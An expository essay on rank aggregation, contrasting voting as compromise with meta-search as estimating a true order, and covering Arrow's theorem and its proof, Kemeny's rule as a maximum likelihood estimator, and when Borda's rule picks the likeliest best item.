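# Rank aggregation in meta-search and in social choice: the assumption of a true ordering and the role of Arrow's theorem

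## Two reasons to combine rankings: reaching a compromise and finding the correct order

Rank aggregation combines several rankings of the same items into one. An election does this when voters rank the candidates and the count has to produce one result. A meta-search engine does it when it sends a query to several search engines and merges the lists they return. Social choice theory, the study of rules that turn individual preferences or judgements into a collective decision, developed around elections, and computer scientists who work on meta-search have borrowed much of its mathematics.

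Voters may disagree because they want different things, while search engines may disagree because some of their rankings are wrong. A method of combining rankings that suits one kind of disagreement doesn't necessarily suit the other, so a method borrowed from voting may not work for meta-search.

### One set of rankings, read twice

Take three items, a, b and c, and three rankings of them.

| Ranking | Top | Middle | Bottom |
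|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, define a vote as a strict ordering of the candidates. Here, "ranking" likewise means a complete order without ties. The three rankings together form a profile, which contains one input ranking for each voter or engine. An aggregation rule is a function that assigns one output ranking to every profile, even those that may never occur in practice. Some voting rules output only a winner, but a page of search results needs the whole order. Borda's rule, a simple example, gives an item one point for each item below it in each input ranking, then sorts the items by total. In this profile, a earns two points from ranking 1, none from ranking 2 and one from ranking 3. Items b and c also total three points, so Borda's rule leaves a three-way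 tie.

Another approach compares the items two at a time. One item has a pairwise majority over another when more than half of the rankings place it higher. Rankings 1 and 3 place a above b, rankings 1 and 2 place b above c, and rankings 2 and 3 place c above a. These two-to-one majorities form a majority cycle, so they do not give an order, even though each input ranking is consistent. No item is a Condorcet winner, meaning one that has a pairwise majority over every other item.

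Suppose first that the rankings belong to three voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow used this same profile in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), with disarmament, cold war and hot war as the alternatives. Arrow thought the pattern also occurred in real politics, and cited the bills on federal aid to education then before the US Congress, where the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools. None of the voters has made a mistake. The cycle arises because their preferences conflict in a way that favours no option over the others. There is no correct order for a rule to find, though it can still treat the voters fairly or unfairly.

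Now suppose the same rankings are the results that three search engines return for the query "lyme disease", with a, b and c as web pages. Suppose also that the pages have a correct order for this query, which exists whatever the engines return, and that each engine reproduces it with some errors. Such an order is called a true order, or ground truth. A true order cannot contain a cycle, so at least one of the three majorities must be wrong. If the true order is a, b, c, then engine 1 has every pair right, engines 2 and 3 each have two of the three pairs wrong, and the majority that places c above a is wrong. The rankings are now evidence about the true order, although here the evidence supports each of the three input rankings equally. It would help to know which engine errs most often, a question that makes no sense under the first reading because no ranking is wrong there.

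### The shape of a meta-search problem

The standard computer science treatment of meta-search as rank aggregation is *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* by Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001). They counted at least 24 general-purpose search engines in February 2001 and took that number as a sign that none satisfied everybody. No engine covered the whole Web, and no single ranking method worked well for all queries. Web page creators manipulated the methods to gain undeserved rank (spam), and some engines had begun to sell placement. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues proposed collecting the top 100 or so results from each of many engines, treating the union of those lists as the set of candidates, applying an aggregation rule, and returning the top 100 of the combined ranking.

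Elections usually have many voters and few candidates, whereas a meta-search has a handful of voters (the search engines) and hundreds of candidates (the pages). Dwork and colleagues ran 38 queries on seven engines and kept the top 100 results from each. On average, the seven lists for a query contained roughly 420 distinct pages. About 284 of these, or two in three, appeared in only one list, 84 in two, 27 in three, about 26 in four to six, and fewer than two in all seven.

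The lists are also incomplete, which the definition of a ranking above does not allow. Dwork and colleagues distinguish a full list, which orders every item, from a partial list, which orders only some of them. A top-d list is a partial list of d items that are all understood to rank above everything else the engine indexed. Search engines routinely produce top-d lists, showing only the first few hundred results, partly to keep their ranking methods confidential and partly for efficiency.

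A page may be missing from an engine's list because the engine ranked it below the cut-off or because the engine never indexed it. The difference matters when counting majorities. Suppose page x appears only in the first engine's list and page y only in the second's. If both engines indexed both pages, the first in effect ranks x above y, the second ranks y above x, and the other five contribute nothing. If neither engine indexed the other's page, neither list compares the two. For majority comparisons, Dwork and colleagues count only the lists that contain both pages. This is a sensible convention, but their lists overlap so little that a "majority" may rest on two or three of them.

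Short, barely overlapping lists could reflect either the different priorities of several search engines or several flawed attempts at one correct order.

### Relativists and rationalists

In *Optimal Group Decisions* (1994), the economist H. Peyton Young gave the two views the names used here. On the "relativist" view, opinions differ largely because people have different preferences or values, and voting aims at a fair compromise between them. On the "rationalist" view, opinions differ because people misperceive the real merit of the options, and voting aims to find the ordering most likely to be correct. The names are a little loaded, since a relativist about voting need not be a relativist about anything else, but the distinction is common. Conitzer and Sandholm draw it without the names. In their version of the first view, it makes no sense to model where the preferences came from, while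 in the second, the votes are noisy estimates of a quality that exists before anyone votes.

Rationalists and relativists disagree about whether voters who made no errors would agree. In the rationalist view, as Young (1995) describes it in *Optimal Voting Rules*, voters would all agree on the best choice if they made no errors of judgement. Relativists don't expect this. Conitzer observes in *The Maximum Likelihood Approach to Voting on Social Networks* that voters may know everything about the situation, understand each other's circumstances perfectly, and still rank the options differently.

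Conitzer also warns that both descriptions are extremes and that many real votes combine them. Voters in a political election have different personal interests in the outcome, but they may also agree that an official should work long hours and disagree about which candidate would do so. Their differing interests call for a compromise, whereas their disagreement about the candidates is over a prediction, and some of them will turn out to be wrong. A ballot reflects both kinds of disagreement, and counting the votes cannot separate them.

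### How the compromise view came to dominate

The rationalist reading is the older one in modern voting theory, and traces of it go back further. *Precursors to Public Choice* (McLean, 2019) describes two medieval schemes that roughly match the two reasons for combining rankings. In the late thirteenth century, the Catalan mathematician Ramon Llull designed elections by pairwise comparison for religious communities, whose members were trying to discern God's will in choosing, for example, an abbot. In 1434 the German churchman Nicholas of Cusa proposed what is now called Borda's rule for electing a Holy Roman emperor. His electors were princes who distrusted one another and had interests to protect.

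The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher, gave the rationalist view its mathematical form in his *Essai* of 1785. *Condorcet's theory of voting* (Young, 1990) summarises his position: one choice is objectively best for society, another second-best and so on, and voters sometimes misperceive which is which. Young's 1994 paper gives an example with two options, a and b. One hundred voters each judge correctly 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, and they vote 55 to 45 for a. If a is better, the probability of this result is proportional to 0.6^55 × 0.4^45. If b is better, it is proportional to 0.6^45 × 0.4^55. The ratio of the first to the second is (0.6/0.4)^10, so the vote is about 58 times as probable if a is better, which makes a the better guess. The same reasoning favours whichever option has more votes, as long as the voters are equally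 reliable and right more often than wrong. Majority rule is then the most accurate procedure as well as a fair one, and its chance of being correct approaches certainty as the group grows.

With three or more options, Condorcet ran into the majority cycle. He worked out the case of three, but his treatment of larger numbers was so obscure that, according to McLean, nobody plausibly reconstructed it until Young in 1988. Young's reconstruction is Kemeny's rule, which outputs the ranking that disagrees with the inputs on the fewest pairs. Few people had tried before then. When the economist Duncan Black looked for the early literature in an Oxford college library in the late 1940s, he found that nobody had cut the pages of the volume containing Borda's paper and Condorcet's commentary on it.

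By then the prevailing idea of what voting is for had changed. Economists wanted a definition of social welfare but had trouble comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, so they tried to build a social ordering from each individual's ordering of the alternatives. Arrow described voting and the market alike as ways of "amalgamating the tastes of many individuals". An individual could rank states of society by income, equality or any other standard, and the theory did not depend on whether the standard was sound. Arrow set aside the idea of an objective social good independent of what individuals desire, calling it a Platonic notion that the modern temperament found meaningless. He also noted that such a philosophy had served to justify government by elites, though he granted that the connection was not a necessary one. Condorcet, for example, believed in an objectively best choice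 and thought that the votes of ordinary, fallible people were the way to find it.

Arrow then proved that no aggregation rule meets a short list of conditions that seem reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, the theorem "set the agenda for contemporary social choice theory", and the view of voting as compromise spread with it. Young wrote in 1994 that this relativist view had dominated for most of the century. Interest in Condorcet's view has since revived, mostly among researchers in computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies voting rules.

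### When a true order is a fair assumption

The rationalist argument assumes that a best option exists. The votes cannot establish this, because the method will find the most probable "correct" order in any profile, even one made up entirely of conflicting tastes. Young takes this objection seriously and responds with cases in which the assumption is plainly reasonable.

A jury is the clearest example of voters trying to find a correct answer. The defendant either committed the crime or did not, so jurors who disagree cannot all be right. Young supposes that twelve jurors, each correct with probability 0.6, all vote to convict, and he puts the probability that the defendant is innocent at less than one in fifty thousand. That figure is actually the probability that all twelve would convict an innocent defendant. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, the probability of innocence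 after the vote is about one in 130. The error does not affect his main point, that a jury's verdict has some probability of being wrong. A restaurant choice by twelve diners has no such probability unless they have first agreed on what they want from the restaurant.

Forecasts are similar. Members of a central bank's board may all want long-run growth but disagree about whether changing interest rates will promote it, and company directors may all want profit but disagree about who should run the firm. In both cases, people agree on the objective but are uncertain about the means. Young extends the argument to politics where that condition holds. If voters have to rank hiring more police, longer prison sentences and training for ex-convicts by how much each reduces crime per dollar, then a correct ranking exists even if nobody knows it. Where the dispute is over values, he thinks it is better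 to treat the choice as a search for consensus. General elections seldom have an agreed objective, so the assumption that a correct ranking exists is much harder to defend there than in a jury room.

Search lies somewhere between the two. Conitzer and Sandholm call the rationalist reading "especially sensible in contexts such as document selection", but only in a parenthesis and without argument. The case for it is that some pages meet a searcher's needs better than others. That case is weaker for some other uses of the same algorithms. Dwork and colleagues also propose rank aggregation for choosing a flight, with one ranking by price, another by number of stops and so on. A ranking by price is an accurate ranking by one criterion, rather than a voter's overall preference or a faulty report of the best order, and the traveller still has to decide how much price counts.

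Young adds that the two views are compatible and, under suitable conditions, lead to the same rule. Someone who assumes a true order may therefore compute the same ranking as someone seeking a compromise. This raises the question of what the assumption changes, and in particular whether the conditions in Arrow's theorem are still justified when there is a correct answer to find, and whether disagreements between search engines are really errors about one order.

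## Arrow's theorem: what it says and why it holds

By Arrow's theorem, no aggregation rule for three or more items and a finite number of voters can meet all five of these conditions: it accepts every possible combination of voter rankings, always returns a consistent ranking, ranks one item above another whenever every voter does, orders each pair of items using only how the voters ordered that pair, and does not give one voter control of the result. Rules that meet any four of them are easy to find.

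### The five conditions

R denotes a profile, and f(R) denotes the output of the rule f. We write x >ᵢ y if voter i ranks item x above item y, x > y if the output ranks x above y, and x ≥ y if the output ranks x above y or ties them. Outputs may contain ties, but here voters' rankings may not. Arrow allowed ties in both, and the theorem holds either way.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule has an output for every possible profile. Formally, f(R) exists for every list R of n rankings of the items, one for each voter. Three items have six strict rankings, so three voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and f has to handle them all.
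- Ordering: the output is always a ranking, perhaps with ties. Formally, for every profile and all items x, y and z, either x ≥ y or y ≥ x (completeness), and if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z (transitivity).
- Unanimity, or "weak Pareto" in most of the literature: if every voter ranks x above y, so does the output. Formally, if x >ᵢ y for every i, then x > y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the output order of two items depends only on how the voters order those two. Formally, take any items x and y and any profiles R and R*. If each voter orders x and y the same way in R* as in R, then x ≥ y in f(R*) exactly when x ≥ y in f(R).
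- Non-dictatorship: no voter always gets their way. Formally, there is no i such that, for every profile and all x and y, x >ᵢ y implies x > y.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the conditions in essentially this form, which became standard after Arrow revised them in 1963 for the second edition of his book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. Arrow's 1950 article had two other conditions in place of unanimity. The first requires that if the output has x above y, it still does after x moves up in voters' rankings. The second requires that for any x and y, some profile produces an output with x above y. Together with IIA, these two conditions imply unanimity. By the second condition, some profile's output has x above y. If x then moves to the top of every voter's ranking, the output still has x above y by the first condition, and every voter now ranks x above y. By IIA, the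 output must then have x above y in every profile where all the voters do.

A dictator in Arrow's sense is anyone who is always on the winning side, even someone who only follows others. The encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, who has no views of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that decides by majority, Zelig and that neighbour always form a majority, so he is a dictator. A search engine that relays another engine's results is in a similar position when it is one of three and the majority decides. Such cases arise only because some profiles never occur. When every profile is possible, a dictator prevails even if everyone else disagrees.

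### Re-ranking an item and deleting it

IIA concerns two profiles over the same items. In the encyclopedia's example, these are the cyclic profile from the previous section (P) and another profile (Q).

| Voter | Profile P | Profile Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | b, a, c |
| 2 | b, c, a | c, a, b |
| 3 | c, a, b | b, c, a |

Voter 1 ranks a above c in both profiles, and voters 2 and 3 rank c above a in both. Only the position of b changes, so IIA requires the output to order a and c the same way for P and Q. Borda's rule violates IIA. All three items tie in P, as shown earlier, but in Q the scores are four for b, three for c and two for a, so c finishes above a.

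Arrow's independence condition differs from the requirement that deleting an item leave the remaining items in the same order. That requirement compares the results for two sets of items, whereas an aggregation rule in Arrow's sense works on one fixed set. Only a family of rules, such as Borda's rule for three candidates, for four, and so on, can therefore satisfy or violate it.

Much of the confusion between the two goes back to Arrow, who motivated IIA with a story about deletion. After voters submit their ranked lists, one of the candidates dies. Arrow thought officials should remove the dead candidate's name from every list and count what remained, because the result should not depend on whether the death came before or after the poll. His example has three voters and four candidates, with four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a fourth. Two voters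 rank the candidates x, y, z, w, and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points, ahead of z with 8, y with 7 and w with 5. If y drops out and the officials recount with three, two and one points, x and z tie on 7, although every voter ranked y below x.

The problem arises only from the recount, since crossing y off the final result would leave x in first place. Arrow also noted in the same article that IIA assumes "a fixed set of alternatives", which his example does not. According to the encyclopedia, Bengt Hansson accused Arrow in 1973 of confusing his condition with another one, while Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman took the opposite view in 1991.

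If deleting items never changes the order of those that remain, the rule must satisfy IIA. Deleting everything except x and y leaves their order unchanged, so that order can depend only on how the voters ranked x and y. However, a rule can satisfy IIA and still reorder the remaining items after a deletion. For example, a meta-search engine that copied engine 1 when the number of candidate pages was odd and engine 2 when it was even would satisfy IIA for each set of pages, but removing one page could reverse the order of all the others.

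Computer scientists call both versions IIA. Conitzer (2005), in *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates*, describes IIA as the requirement that the "presence or absence of other candidates" should not affect the relative ranking of two, and adds that Arrow's theorem rules this out for any reasonable voting rule. This conclusion is sound because the deletion version implies Arrow's. Conitzer calls it the strongest form of the criterion, but a reader could still think that Arrow assumed more than he did. Davenport and Kalagnanam, in *A Computational Study of the Kemeny Rule for Preference Aggregation*, keep to Arrow's sense, in which the order inside a subset should stay the same when voters change how they rank items outside it. Both kinds of change occur in meta-search, where an engine may move a page up or down its list, or the page may disappear from the Web.

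Lu and Boutilier (2010) study deletion as a separate problem in *The Unavailable Candidate Model*. In one of their examples, a hiring committee ranks the applicants, knowing that some may take other jobs, and then makes its offer to the highest-ranked applicant who is still available. With the cyclic profile P, the committee can do no better than adopt one of its members' rankings, say a, b, c. If b withdraws, the committee's order of a and c is unchanged and the job goes to a, although two of the three members prefer c.

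### The proof

The proof tracks which groups of voters can determine how the output orders a pair of items. A group is decisive on x over y if the output has x > y whenever every member ranks x above y, whatever the other voters do. A group is decisive if this holds for every pair. By unanimity, the group of all voters is decisive. The proof then shrinks this group step by step until only one voter is left.

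The proof begins by showing that a group which wins one pair against the opposition of everyone else wins every pair. Suppose that in some profile all the members of a group G have x above y, all the other voters have y above x, and the output has x > y. By IIA, the output has x > y in every profile where the voters split this way over x and y. Now suppose there is a third item, z, and that the members of G rank x first, then y, then z, while all the others put y above both x and z. The split over x and y gives x > y. Everyone has y above z, so unanimity gives y > z. Transitivity then gives x > z. The voters outside G can order x and z either way, so by IIA the output has x > z whenever all the members of G do, which makes G decisive on x over z.

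A similar profile replaces the upper item of the pair instead of the lower one. Let the members of G rank z, then x, then y, and let the others put x below both y and z. Unanimity gives z > x, the split over x and y gives x > y, and transitivity gives z > y. The others could order y and z either way, so G is decisive on z over y. Repeating these two replacements extends G's decisiveness from any pair to any other. For example, decisiveness on x over z gives decisiveness on y over z, which in turn gives decisiveness on y over x, the reverse of the original pair.

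Next, a decisive group with more than one member always contains a smaller decisive group. Divide such a group G into two parts, G₁ and G₂, with at least one voter in each, and give the voters these rankings:

| Voters | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | a | b | c |
| G₂ | b | c | a |
| Everyone else | c | a | b |

This is the cyclic profile again, with groups in place of single voters. Everyone in G ranks b above c, and G is decisive, so the output has b > c. By completeness, either b > a or a ≥ b. If b > a, then G₂ has won that pair against everyone else, because only voters in G₂ rank b above a. If a ≥ b, then a > c by transitivity, since b > c, and G₁ has won that pair against everyone else, because only voters in G₁ rank a above c. In both cases, one part of G has won a pair against everyone else, so that part is decisive on every pair.

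Repeating this step, starting with all the voters, gives smaller and smaller decisive groups. Because the number of voters is finite, the process ends with a decisive group of one, and that voter is a dictator. A rule that satisfies the first four conditions therefore violates the fifth. With infinitely many voters the process need not end, and some rules meet all five conditions. The proof also needs a third item to show that a group decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. With only two items, majority rule meets all five conditions.

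The proof relies mainly on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If a group prevails on x and y in one profile, IIA implies that it prevails in every profile where voters split the same way on that pair. Transitivity then extends the result to other pairs.

Arrow's 1950 proof covered two individuals and three alternatives, though he noted that the result holds for any number of individuals. He first showed that when the two disagree about a pair, the output must be a tie, since otherwise one of them would decide the order of every pair. For example, one search engine might return a, b, c and another c, a, b. Both rank a above b, so the output must too. They disagree about b and c, so those tie, which puts a above c. But they also disagree about a and c, so those should tie, which is a contradiction.

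### Which rules fail which conditions

The table assumes at least three voters and leaves out unrestricted domain, because all the rules below accept every profile. Kemeny's rule, which minimises pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings, sometimes yields several equally good rankings and needs a fixed way to choose among them.

| Rule | Ordering | Unanimity | IIA | Non-dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
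| Pairwise majority | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Borda's rule | Meets | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| Kemeny's rule | Meets | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| One fixed ranking for every profile | Meets | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Always copying engine 1 | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails |

Profiles P and Q show how the first three rules fail. Pairwise majority puts c above a in both, as IIA requires, but in P the majorities form a cycle. Borda's rule changes the order of a and c between the profiles, as shown above, and Kemeny's rule can too. In Q the majorities agree with the order b, c, a, so Kemeny's rule returns it. In P the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b each disagree with the inputs on four pairs, and the other three orders disagree on five. If the tie-break picks a, b, c, Kemeny's rule breaks IIA by putting a above c in P and below it in Q. If the tie-break picks one of the other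 two, the rule breaks IIA on a different pair. Davenport and Kalagnanam note that Kemeny's rule still satisfies a weaker, local form of independence.

The fixed ranking is the rule Arrow called the Platonic case. It satisfies IIA because votes can't change the output, but it ignores even a unanimous vote against it. Arrow's 1950 condition against fixing an output order in advance excluded this rule. Estimating a true order is different, because the estimate depends on the engines' lists. Someone who believes that a query has a correct order of pages, but doesn't know what it is, needs those lists as evidence and will change the estimate when they change. A rule for doing this can respect unanimity and need not resemble a fixed ranking.

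### Rankings of any kind

Arrow's theorem is about functions that take a list of rankings and return a ranking. Its conditions are the same whether x >ᵢ y means that voter i prefers x, that juror i thinks x more likely, or that engine i gives x a higher relevance score. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "A theorem is a theorem," however its terms are interpreted. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, similarly says that voting rules can combine judgements or preferences of any kind, such as survey opinions on what to do about Iraq or website visitors' rankings of Grateful Dead performances. Real engines return incomplete lists, but if a rule must also work when every engine lists every candidate page, the theorem applies to it in those cases.

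*Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989) debates whether democracy escapes Arrow's theorem if votes are judgements about the common good instead of preferences. Estlund thought this change was not enough, because the theorem covers every function from individual rankings to a collective one. If the common good is itself a function of individual interests, the theorem applies to it as well as to the vote.

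Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld replied that when voters are all judging the same quality, a larger difference in quality between two options should tend to produce a larger majority for the better one. If the majorities between neighbouring options also favour the better option, then every majority agrees with one order, so there are no cycles. Their argument is about which profiles are likely to occur, so it gives up unrestricted domain and does not contradict the theorem.

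Pairwise majority satisfies the other four conditions if the profiles that produce cycles can be ruled out. With three voters and three items, only 12 of the 216 profiles are cyclic. For preferences, the best-known restriction is Duncan Black's. If the options lie along a line, such as porridge from cold to hot, and everybody likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side, then majorities among an odd number of voters never cycle. In 1950 Arrow also considered restricting the profiles. He kept IIA and concluded that people's ethical norms would have to be similar enough to avoid the problem.

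A shared true order is a different kind of similarity. It gives the engines one target, but it doesn't limit the rankings they may return, because an engine that makes random errors can produce any order. Cyclic profiles therefore remain possible, and a meta-search engine must still answer the query when majority preferences cycle. Judging doesn't prevent cycles in practice either, at least when there are few judges. Davenport and Kalagnanam cite a study of Olympic figure skating by Michel Truchon that found majority cycles involving 9 of 23 skaters. Mackie reports that cycles are absent or trivial in mass electorates, but a meta-search engine with seven sources is more like a skating panel.

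Assuming a true order makes the ordering condition easier to defend. Arrow justified the condition by saying that collective choices should be rational, and in 1954 the economist James Buchanan objected that this attributed to a group a property of individuals. That dispute doesn't need settling if the output is an estimate of a true order, because the estimate must itself be an order. Weakening the condition also gains little. Allan Gibbard showed that if ties may be intransitive but strict preferences may not, and the other conditions stay, the only remaining rules are oligarchies, in which a fixed group gets its way whenever its members agree and each member can block any strict preference opposed to their own.

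Unanimity is also hard to give up, because if the engines are right more often than wrong, their unanimous agreement is good evidence of the true ordering. The moral case for non-dictatorship is weaker in meta-search, since copying the most accurate engine would treat nobody unfairly, but it would discard the information in the other engines' rankings.

The usual reasons for the remaining condition, IIA, have little to do with accuracy. Arrow saw IIA, together with the use of rankings alone, as a way to avoid comparing different people's satisfaction. The same reasoning excludes scores, which carry more information than ranks. In 1963 he added that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. This argument is unconvincing according to the encyclopedia, which gives an example based on Mackie's earlier work. In the 2000 US presidential election, IIA would make the collective ranking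 of Bush and Gore independent of what voters thought of Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot and his support was as observable as theirs.

The encyclopedia cites McLean's defence of IIA, which is that giving it up allows strategic voting. Under Borda's rule, for example, a voter can help a favourite by insincerely ranking its strongest rival last. Mackie, who criticises IIA, says that almost all the subjects in one set of voting experiments rejected it. Another objection applies if the input rankings are evidence about one true order. Where the engines rank b may then help to show whether a belongs above c, but IIA forbids the rule to use that information.

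## From a true order and random error to Kemeny's rule

Using rankings as evidence about a true order requires an assumption about how voters make errors. A noise model is such an assumption, and it assigns a probability to each input ranking for every possible true order. An aggregation rule can then choose the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the order that makes the observed rankings most probable. Condorcet's noise model, the simplest one, leads to Kemeny's rule.

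### The likelihood of a ranking

In Condorcet's model the items have an unknown true order. Each voter compares the items two at a time and gets each comparison right with the same probability p, which is above 1/2. Errors are independent across voters and across each voter's comparisons. Young admits that one can quibble with the realism of these assumptions but keeps them because they simplify the calculation.

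Condorcet's *Essai* has an example with 60 voters and three items. The voters put a above b by 33 to 27, b above c by 42 to 18, and c above a by 35 to 25, which is a majority cycle. Suppose the true order is a, b, c, and each voter orders a pair correctly with probability p. Then 33 voters were right about a and b and 27 were wrong, and the probability of that split is proportional to p^33 × (1−p)^27. The number of ways to choose which 33 voters were right is the same for every possible true order, so it doesn't affect the comparison. On b and c, 42 were right and 18 wrong, and on a and c, 25 were right and 35 wrong. Multiplying the three terms gives p^100 × (1−p)^80.

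The same steps work for any number of voters and items. With n voters and m items there are M = n × m(m−1)/2 pairwise votes in all. Let s be the number that agree with a candidate order, which Young calls the order's support. The likelihood of the order is then proportional to

p^s × (1−p)^(M−s) = (1−p)^M × (p/(1−p))^s.

The factor (1−p)^M is the same for every order. Since p is above 1/2, p/(1−p) is greater than 1, so the likelihood rises with s and the most probable order is the one with the most support.

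| Candidate order | Agreeing votes on a and b | On b and c | On a and c | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a | 27 | 42 | 35 | 104 |
| a, b, c | 33 | 42 | 25 | 100 |
| b, a, c | 27 | 42 | 25 | 94 |
| c, a, b | 33 | 18 | 35 | 86 |
| c, b, a | 27 | 18 | 35 | 80 |
| a, c, b | 33 | 18 | 25 | 76 |

The estimate is b, c, a. It ranks b above a even though a majority prefers a, because that majority is the narrowest of the three. With three items, the estimate always resolves a cycle by reversing its narrowest majority. When there is no cycle, the estimate agrees with every majority.

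The remaining M−s votes, here 180 − 104 = 76, are the pairwise disagreements between the candidate order and the voters. The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently, so M−s is the sum of the distances from the candidate order to the input rankings. Maximising support therefore minimises total distance, and Kemeny's rule chooses the order that does this.

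The value of p does not affect which order wins, but it greatly affects how much to trust the winner. If all six orders were equally likely before the vote, the order b, c, a has a probability of about 82 percent when p is 0.6. When p is 0.51, its probability is only 27 percent, and that of a, b, c is 23 percent.

The mathematician John Kemeny reached the rule in 1959 without assuming a true order. He wanted the ranking that best averages the voters' opinions. According to Young, he left open whether that ranking should minimise the sum of its distances from the voters' rankings (the median) or the sum of the squared distances (the mean). Only the median matches Condorcet's estimate. Young also prefers the median as a compromise. In his example, 21 of 41 voters rank a, b, c, but the mean ranking is b, a, c, because squaring gives extra weight to the 11 voters with the opposite order, c, b,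 a.

### Errors in whole rankings

In Condorcet's model, a voter's pairwise judgments can form a cycle. If the true order is a, b, c, a voter can judge a above b, b above c and c above a, getting two comparisons right and one wrong. If each comparison is independently right with probability p, a voter's judgments of three items form a cycle with probability p(1−p), or 24 percent at p = 0.6. Search engines return ranked lists, which cannot contain cycles.

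Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, describe the usual way to rule out cyclic answers, which is for the voter to discard them and start again. This gives the Mallows model, which Mallows published in 1957. The probability of a ranking at Kendall tau distance d from the true order is φ^d / Z, where φ = (1−p)/p and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Z doesn't depend on the true order, because relabelling the items turns any true order into any other. The probability of a profile is therefore proportional to φ raised to the total distance, and since φ is below 1, the maximum likelihood estimate is again Kemeny's ranking.

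Starting again changes how accurate the voters are. With three items and p = 0.6, φ is 2/3 and Z is about 3.52, so a voter returns the full true order only 28 percent of the time. The chance of ranking two neighbours in the true order correctly is still exactly 0.6, but for the top and bottom items it rises to about 0.66. This is slightly more realistic, since a very good page should be easier to tell from a bad one than from another good one. Conitzer and Sandholm mention a further extension, by Mohamed Drissi and Michel Truchon, in which p increases with the distance between two items in the true order. This extension produces other rules.

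Statisticians had derived the same estimate before Young did, but had not connected it to Kemeny's rule. Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, credits Feigin and Cohen with deriving it for the Mallows model in 1978.

### The likeliest ranking and the likeliest best item

Kemeny's rule finds the most probable complete order, but the item at the top of that order is not always the one most likely to be best. Young gives another example, with 60 voters, in which b beats a by 37 to 23, c beats a by 31 to 29, and c beats b by 31 to 29. Since c beats both of the others, there is no cycle. The supports are 99 for c, b, a; 97 for b, c, a; 95 for b, a, c; 85 for c, a, b; 83 for a, c, b; and 81 for a, b, c. The most probable order is c, b, a at every p.

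The probability that an item is best is the sum of the probabilities of all the orders that put it first. Let x = p/(1−p). If all six orders were equally likely beforehand, the probability that c is best is proportional to x^99 + x^85, and the probability that b is best is proportional to x^97 + x^95. The more likely of the two orders with c first is more likely than either order with b first, but the other order with c first is much less likely. As a result, b is more likely than c to be the best item when x is between 1 and about 1.253, which means p is between 0.5 and about 0.556.

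| p | Probability that c, b, a is the true order | That c is best | That b is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 23% | 36% | 41% |
| 0.55 | 45% | 47% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 61% | 61% | 39% |

In one profile with these totals, 31 voters rank c, b, a; 23 rank a, b, c; and 6 rank b, a, c. More than half the voters put c first, but b is the better guess if the voters are only slightly better than chance, because 29 voters put c last and none puts b last.

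Borda's rule picks b here, with 66 points against 62 for c and 52 for a. When p is near 1/2, the orders that put the Borda winner first also have the highest total likelihood. This is because x is then only slightly above 1, so x^s is almost linear in s, and adding the likelihoods of several orders amounts to adding their supports. The two orders with b first have supports of 97 and 95. Their sum, 192, is twice b's Borda score plus 60, because the votes on a and c count once in each direction. For c the sum is 184, twice 62 plus 60. The 60 is the same for every candidate, so only the Borda scores affect the comparison.

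Procaccia and colleagues prove this for any number of items, and extend it to choosing the set of k items most likely to contain the best one. For any number of voters and items, the optimal set is one with the highest Borda scores when p is close enough to 1/2. With 60 voters and three items, the bound in the proof requires p to be within 10^−54 of 1/2, whereas in Young's example the Borda winner stays ahead up to p = 0.556. In simulations with ten items, ten voters and a more ordinary p of 0.55, Borda's rule did much better than Kemeny's at including the best item, and almost as well as the exact optimum. At p = 0.6 the gap narrowed, and most methods did well. The simulated voters followed the Mallows model exactly, so the simulations did not test how the rules compare when errors follow some other pattern.

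A search page needs something between a single winner and a complete order of several hundred pages. Procaccia and colleagues also consider finding the top k items in the right order. For p near 1/2, the best choice is the ordered list that maximizes the sum of its items' Borda scores minus the number of pairwise votes that contradict the list's order. With k = 1 this is Borda's rule, and with k equal to the number of items it is Kemeny's. They suggest that a fairly small k may serve meta-search better than Kemeny's rule, because users rarely look beyond the first 50 or so results, but they did not test this on search data. The number of possible lists also grows quickly with k. With 420 candidate pages there are about 74 million ordered lists of three, so trying every list of 50 is infeasible.

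### The gap in Young's treatment of the winner

Young had already argued that Borda's rule picks the item most likely to be best when p is near 1/2, but his calculation does not quite fit the model he meant to use. Procaccia and colleagues say only that he worked with a variation of it. Elkind and Shah explain the problem in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* and credit Procaccia and colleagues with the correction. To find the probability that an item is best, Young appears to have treated the true pairwise comparisons as independent, which allows them to form a cycle. If a is the best of four items, for example, his calculation counts all eight combinations of comparisons among b, c and d, including two cycles that a true order rules out.

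With three items, only one pair is left once the best item is fixed, and one pair cannot form a cycle. The threshold of 0.556 is therefore the same under both calculations. (The example does contradict a remark by Elkind and Shah that the Borda and Kemeny winners always coincide when there are three items: Kemeny's is c and Borda's is b.)

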